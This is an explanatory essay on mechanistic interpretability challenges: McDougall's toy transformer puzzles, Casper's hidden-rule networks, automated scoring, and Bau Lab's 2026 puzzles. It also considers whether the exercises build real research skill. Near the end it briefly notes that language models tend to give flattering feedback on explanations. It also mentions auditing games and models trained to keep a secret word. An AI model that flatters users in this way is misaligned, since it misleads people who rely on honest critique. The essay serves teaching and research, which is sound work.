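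The network also needs the last digit of A + B. Some first-layer heads attend equally to both digits. Others follow the order in reverse and, combined with a head that follows it forwards, pass on both digits. By the end of the first layer, the last digit of the sum corresponds to a point on a circle in the residual stream, and the carry has its own direction. By the end of the second layer, a single angle determines the answer. The ten digits are evenly spaced around the circle, and the network outputs the digit nearest to that angle.

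A circle handles the "mod 10" because counting past 9 returns to 0. If the digits are in numerical order, 36 degrees apart, then 7 + 8 is 15 steps, or 540 degrees. That is one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is where the 5 is. A carry adds one more step and gives 6.

McDougall couldn't establish how the network produces the correct angle. Averaging the arrows for two digits gives an arrow halfway between them, rather than one at the sum of their angles. He guessed that the network uses trigonometric identities, as Nanda's modular addition network does, but he didn't have time to verify this conclusively. His account of the second layer is also partly a guess. Ablating its heads raised the loss less than ablating the two most important heads in the first layer, so he thought they mainly refined the first layer's output and handled repeated carries.

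Fewer people sent in strong solutions than in August, which McDougall attributed to the problem's difficulty. Andy Arditi sent in the best solution. He found the most important directions in the weights using Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into waves.

### August: the first letter that has occurred only once

The August network works with the ten letters from a to j. For "abacb", it has to give these answers:

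| String so far | Letters that have occurred once | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a |
| ab | a, b | a |
| aba | b | b |
| abac | b, c | b |
| abacb | c | c |

McDougall followed paths from a letter's embedding, through one head in each layer, to the logits. Logit attribution for single heads is not enough to explain this network, because second-layer heads use the output of first-layer heads. Some of these paths lower the logits of repeated letters, and others raise the logits of letters that are likely to be the answer.

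The suppressing paths start with first-layer heads that attend from a letter to an earlier copy of it. In "abacb", the second a attends to the first a, and the second b to the first b. This leaves a signal in the residual stream at the third and fifth positions, marking the letters there as repeats. In the second layer, the signal changes the keys, so heads attend more to these two positions, and it changes the values that the heads copy. As a result, the heads lower the logits for a and b, leaving c as the best answer.

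Suppression can't decide between b and c at the fourth position, where each has occurred once. The boosting paths favour b because it came earlier. First-layer heads attend to early letters that differ from the current one, and second-layer heads use this information to raise those letters' logits. An early letter is more likely to be the first unique one, and each later letter that differs from it adds a little evidence that it hasn't been repeated. This is clearest at the second position, where the first letter is the right answer exactly when the second letter is different.

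The boosting paths are easy to miss. Many positions each attend weakly to an early letter, and a second-layer head then attends weakly to many of those positions, so no single attention pattern stands out. McDougall could see the paths once he had calculated how much each one added to each letter's logit.

As in the sorting network, the heads divide the vocabulary. In the second layer, the first head covers a and c, the second covers d, e, f and j, and the third covers b, g, h and i. At the end of "abacb", the first head lowers a and raises c, while the third lowers b. The same pair of heads can suppress one letter and boost another, so calling either head "the duplicate remover" is misleading.

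McDougall might have expected a more even split than two, four and four, and he thought a network of this design could have learned a better algorithm in many ways. The model is about 99 per cent accurate. It weighs clues that usually point to the right letter, so it can get some strings wrong. McDougall left these weaknesses in deliberately. He judged Arditi's and Connor Kissane's solutions joint best and gave Rick Goldstein an honourable mention.

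### July and January

The July network classifies sequences of 20 tokens between a start and an end marker. In an obvious two-layer design, the first layer would have each token in the second half of the sequence attend to its mirror image, and the second layer would have the end marker collect any mismatches. McDougall published an explanation of what the trained network does and recommended it to August's solvers because he expected the two problems to need similar methods. Acelas reports in *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* that the network failed on certain sets of sequences.

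For January, McDougall trained the same design on three kinds of text. The easy version strings together the 100 most common three-letter words in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in proportion to how often they occur there. The medium version uses the same words equally often, so word frequency is no longer a clue. The hard version uses ordinary text from the internet. He appears never to have posted a solution or set another challenge. *Solving Cryptograms by Designing a Transformer* builds a circuit for the same kind of cipher by hand, using the statistics of English, but McDougall's networks may have learned a different algorithm.

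## What do the exercises train, and how can a solver know the answer is right?

McDougall read the submissions himself and credited the best ones. He knew what each network had to compute, because he had trained it, but he didn't always know how it did so. For example, he never established how the addition network computes its angle, and he learned from a solver that the running-sum task needs no MLP layer. Other organisers have tried stricter ways of checking.

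### Casper's hidden rules

Stephen Casper, whose challenges gave McDougall the idea for his own, kept the task secret. In February 2023 he published two trained networks that each sort inputs into two classes. Solvers had to recover the rule he had used to label the training data and explain how the network applied it. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper complained that interpretability researchers tended to pick models and tasks that suited their methods, a choice his challenges did not allow.

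Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), they explain one network, which classified images of handwritten digits. Of the 200 neurons in its last hidden layer, 121 do nothing, 48 respond to images that resemble a particular handwritten "1", and 31 respond to images that resemble its negative. The network outputs class 1 if either of the last two groups is active enough, and class 0 otherwise.

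They wrote the rule as a similarity score: subtract 0.5 from every pixel of the reference "1", multiply by the matching pixel of the image, and add up the results. High and low scores give class 1, and scores in between give class 0. Casper had actually used a distance, the sum of the absolute differences between matching pixels. The two rules are nearly the same. If a reference pixel *c* is 0 or 1, and the image pixel *x* lies between them, then

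|*x* − *c*| = *c* − 2*x*(*c* − 0.5)

The distance summed over the image is a constant minus twice the score. Only grey pixels in the reference image make a difference. Casper confirmed the answer.

Zero ablation misled Heimersheim and Hobbhahn at first. The neurons that detect the negative have a resting value below zero, so setting them to zero pushed almost every image into class 1. The two solvers then set neurons to their lowest observed value instead. For images that resembled the negative, removing the 31 neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the 48 had hardly any effect. For images that resembled the "1", it was the other way round.

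Their last test was causal scrubbing, which replaces values inside the network with values from other inputs, chosen so that the swaps should make no difference if the explanation is right. A neuron that supposedly does nothing can take its value from any image. A detector that should be inactive can take its value from any other image where it should also be inactive, and an active detector can take its value from an image with a similar score. With all these swaps made at once, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same.

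Casper published the reference image as a hint, which he later regretted. One person used it to find the rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability. Finding the correct rule therefore didn't prove that a solver understood the network.

### A solution with an asterisk

Casper's other network was a one-layer transformer that reads two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs 0 or 1. He later revealed the rule:

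1. Start with *z* = 0, and add 3 if *x*² is less than 200√*y*.
2. Subtract 2 if *y*² is less than 600√*x*.
3. Round *x*^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to *z*.
4. If *x* + *y* is less than 133 and *z* is less than −3, add 5.5.
5. Output 0 if *z* is negative, and 1 otherwise.

For *x* = 9 and *y* = 100, step 1 adds 3 and step 2 does nothing. In step 3, 9^1.5 is 27, which leaves a remainder of 3, so *z* becomes 3 + 3 − 5 = 1. Step 4 does nothing, and the output is 1.

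The rule's outputs form a pattern of curves and bars when plotted on a grid with a row for each *x* and a column for each *y*. In a companion post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) argued that the network had mostly memorised these shapes. When they fixed every head's attention at its average, the network gave the same answer in 92.9 per cent of cases. With attention fixed, the residual stream is a constant plus one vector that depends on *x* and another that depends on *y*. Two directions in it determine nearly all of the output. Along each, the network in effect looks up a number for *x* and a number for *y*, adds them, and compares the total with a threshold. It outputs 1 if both totals pass, and the MLP layer does little more than combine the two results. Causal scrubbing of this explanation preserved about 94 per cent of the full network's labels.

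Casper declared the challenge solved, with the caveat that the solvers had not found his rule. They had instead made a strong case that nobody could feasibly recover it from the network's weights. Casper took this as evidence against the idea that neural networks are fundamentally discovering programs. This network seemed to label points by interpolating from nearby examples. A solver who guessed all five steps of the rule would have known how Casper made the data, but would have been wrong to present those steps as the network's algorithm.

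### Two explanations of the same network

Another solver disagreed with that account later the same year, in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*. Each row of the grid either is all 0s or all 1s, or switches between them once or twice. The solver argued that the network learns which pattern each row has and roughly where it switches. Individual neurons push a whole row, or one end of it, towards 0 or 1. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 were enough to match the network's output in 98.7 per cent of cases.

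Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected nothing interesting in the attention. When the later solver fixed every head except one at its average, the match with the full network was 97.1 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent when all heads were fixed. That head seems to carry information about *y*. This is a reason to doubt that the attention is just noise, though a single very noisy head could produce the same result.

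The two explanations may be partly compatible, because one describes the residual stream before the MLP layer and the other describes the neurons inside it. But the later solver pointed out that if the first explanation is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to catch the mistake. Causal scrubbing can only rule out explanations that predict a different result from the one observed, so the most useful experiment is one where two plausible explanations predict different results.

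The solver also set the weights of a similar transformer by hand, and that transformer reproduced Casper's rule perfectly. This proves that such a mechanism can do the task, but the trained network may still do it another way. The same is true of the 38-weight circuit that Wilhelm designed for the running-sum challenge. His circuit has no MLP layer, although McDougall's trained network uses one.

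### Scoring by computer

Alejandro Acelas wanted solvers to have a clear sign of success. He took the idea from cybersecurity, where people practise by breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text, which proves they got in. He set three challenges in which a program scores the answer on held-out test data.

The easiest uses McDougall's palindrome network with all the weights of one first-layer head set to zero. Solvers have to work out what the remaining three heads do and what is missing, then choose weights for the disabled head that supply it. They may not look at the original weights or use gradient descent, the usual way to train networks. The score objectively measures whether the repair works, but not whether it matches what the head used to do. A perfect repair must differ from the original head, because the original network misclassified some sequences.

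In the second challenge, solvers may run a network only on short inputs, where it adds binary numbers of one or two digits. They have to predict its output on longer inputs, on which Acelas trained it to do a different but related task. The third network normally copies every other token, but does something else when the input fits one of five secret patterns. Solvers have to find the patterns without running huge numbers of inputs. Acelas had made only preliminary attempts to solve these two challenges, and warned that they might be impossible with the tools of the time.

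Organisers can also know the answer by building the network themselves. For *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the trading firm Jane Street designed a network that outputs 0 for almost every input, and published all its weights. Its designers know the intended mechanism, which nobody does for a trained network, but solvers get less practice with the untidy solutions that training tends to produce.

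### A well-tested answer: counting different letters

David Bau's lab revived the monthly format in April 2026 with *Max of List* (2026), a challenge to work out how two networks find the largest number in a list. The first network has one attention layer and handles single digits. The second has two layers and receives numbers up to 99 as two separate digits, so it can't pick the largest digit. In 47, 52, 39, the largest digit is the 9 in 39, but the largest number is 52.

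For May, the lab set *Count Unique Tokens* (2026). A network with 9,600 weights reads ten letters from a to j and outputs how many different ones there are. For "aabcaafaaa" the answer is 4. It has two layers of four heads and no MLP layer. Eric Enouen, in *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* (2026), argues that it splits the alphabet into four groups, each with its own second-layer head:

| Letters | How the network counts them |
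|---|---|
| b | The head attends to b if there is one, and otherwise to the start marker |
| f | The head attends to f if there is one, and otherwise to d, g or h |
| a, d, g, h | Each first-layer head looks for one of these letters and adds a signal to later positions. The second-layer head reads the collected signals near the end |
| c, e, i, j | Each first-layer head adds a signal for one of these letters at the answer position. The signals weaken the second-layer head's attention to the start marker |

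The limitation that stopped the November network from computing a sum helps here. A head that attends only to the letter "a" gives the same output for one "a" as for seven, so repeats make no difference.

The last group works by cancellation. The start marker pushes the answer towards low counts, and the signal for each of the four letters points almost exactly opposite to the head's usual query. The match between the query and the start marker's key falls from 19.2 with none of the letters present to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 with one, two, three and four, so the predicted count rises.

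Enouen tested the grouping by mean-ablating each second-layer head. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent on inputs that contained the head's letters and stayed at 100 per cent on inputs that didn't. Even a small error can produce the 0 per cent, because missing a single letter makes a count wrong. The 100 per cent shows that the head isn't needed for anything else. Enouen also found that the predicted count dropped by roughly the number of different letters from the head's group that appeared in the input. In "aabcaafaaa", removing the head for a, d, g and h should therefore lower the predicted count from 4 to about 3.

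Another experiment tested the claim that signals build up along the sequence. Accuracy was 100 per cent when Enouen forced the head for a, d, g and h to attend only to the last letter other than b or f, but 0.2 per cent when the head had to attend to the first such letter. The evidence for the cancellation is weaker because it consists mainly of measurements. A better test would be to change the query directly and check that the count changes as predicted.

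Ablating one head at a time worked because this network appears to have no backup heads like those in GPT-2 Small. Backup components seem irrelevant until you remove the main one, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) treats finding them as a problem in its own right. A solver who sees no effect from an ablation should try removing components together before ruling any out.

How much of a network an explanation has to cover also depends on the standard applied. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has published a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, the largest one its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. Enouen's explanation covers a network 300 times that size, but the Center probably requires much more detail.

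### How difficult should a challenge be?

After the addition task drew fewer strong solutions, McDougall set the easier sorting task in October and received more submissions than ever. In November he gave hints during the month. He said he wanted to make the problem more accessible and reach more people, and that he would still credit the best solution. October's increase may partly reflect a growing audience, but the difficulty of these problems does put people off.

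The time the exercises take varies widely. Acelas thought someone who knew the basic tools could repair the palindrome network in a weekend. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who called themselves "somewhat experienced", needed about 24 working hours for each of Casper's challenges, plus a couple of days for further tests and writing up. The solver who offered a different explanation of the transformer spent about a month on it, after making no progress in an earlier attempt of a few days. Several others told Casper they were stuck.

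Bau's lab offered an easier and a harder version in April, and a starter notebook each month. It asked solvers for a clean notebook, separate from their rough work, with clear reasoning and labelled plots, so they practise presenting a result as well as finding one. When someone at a lab meeting in March 2026 asked whether the lab would solve the problems itself before releasing them, there was no clear answer. The lab took a break from June to August and promised a new problem for September, but it does not appear to have released one by early December.

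### Do people learn from the exercises?

The evidence comes mostly from people who enjoyed the exercises. At the same meeting, a researcher in Bau's lab recalled taking up McDougall's challenges while first learning interpretability. The researcher described them as "so much fun" and a good way to put reading into practice, and wanted to revive the series.

*BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* earned a place on the podium, though it was a first attempt at such a problem by someone who had no formal training in AI safety or mathematics and had only followed the ARENA curriculum. The task was fairly hard. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* explains that a network predicted eight yes-or-no features of a text, and solvers had to find the one that a linear probe couldn't read from a middle layer. That feature was whether the text was about a country. The layer stored it only as a signal for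 whether the text was about exactly one of two topics, a country or food, so you can't recover it from that signal without knowing whether the text was about food.

Neither account shows how much the exercises helped. People who do badly rarely write about it, and people who spend a weekend on attention heads for fun might have become good researchers anyway. Bau's lab also hoped to see from submissions what the many students who write to it can do. If the exercises identify talent well, successful solvers will tend to do well later even if the exercises taught them nothing. A fair test would compare solvers with similar people who spent the same hours on small research projects.

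There is still a good case for practice with answers you can check. Nanda's 2025 guide for new researchers sorts research skills by how quickly you get feedback. You can find out within hours whether your code works and what an experiment shows, but it takes months to find out whether you choose good research questions. A challenge gives you plenty of practice at designing and interpreting experiments and at abandoning a wrong idea, but none at choosing a question, because the organiser has already chosen it. A worked solution can also reveal mistakes you would otherwise miss.

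### Do the habits carry over to real models?

Casper was sceptical about toy problems, including his own, and thought later challenges should move beyond them. A reader of his retrospective replied that toy problems need few resources, let more people take part, and help isolate one difficulty at a time. Casper answered that relying on them had helped make the field relatively unproductive.

Nanda has moved in the same direction. His guide lists interpreting toy models trained on algorithmic tasks among the field's past fads, including his own work on modular addition. He thinks researchers have already shown that such models can sometimes be understood, and he doubts that more detailed findings will generalise. Exceptions include the work of Urdshals and Urdshals, who turned McDougall's sorting task into a study of how attention heads come to specialise.

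This is mainly an objection to toy models as research. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about fads or novelty in their first projects, and he still recommends parts of ARENA. But he wants them to spend at most a month (about 200 working hours) on the basics before starting throwaway projects of one to five days each. A single hard challenge could easily take up a large part of that month.

Of the habits these exercises train, expecting a complete answer is the most likely to mislead. Enouen could assign every letter to a mechanism, but Nanda now thinks that completely reverse-engineering a language model is "basically doomed". In his view, these models have some understandable structure that drives their important behaviour, plus a very long tail of minor heuristics. A researcher has to decide which parts are worth explaining, which a challenge that rewards full coverage doesn't teach.

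A problem with a known answer can also use a language model instead of a toy network. One starter project Nanda suggests uses language models that other researchers have trained to keep a word secret, and the beginner tries as many methods as possible to find it. As in Casper's challenges, someone knows the answer, but the models are much closer to the ones researchers care about.

### What if an AI can do the exercise?

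Nanda told beginners in September 2025 that language models were already better than them at interpretability. By then, simple AI agents could solve some auditing games, in which researchers give a model a hidden property and investigators try to find it. Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of language models on the monthly challenges, but current models can very likely solve at least the easier ones. A good result on McDougall's problems would be hard to interpret, because his solutions have been online since 2023 and a model may have been trained on them.

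This makes a polished notebook weaker evidence of its author's ability, which matters to a lab that uses submissions to assess students. Automatic scoring has the same problem, since the program can't identify who chose the weights. Asking the solver in an interview to predict the result of a new ablation would be more informative.

Nanda recommends that learners use a language model as a tutor for the ARENA exercises, but not copy its code. For research code, where the aim is to get results, he recommends AI help without that restriction. He also suggests asking a model to criticise your explanation, and telling it that someone else wrote the explanation, because models tend to give flattering feedback. He doubts that this will expose many flaws in an argument, so the solver still needs to run the experiments.
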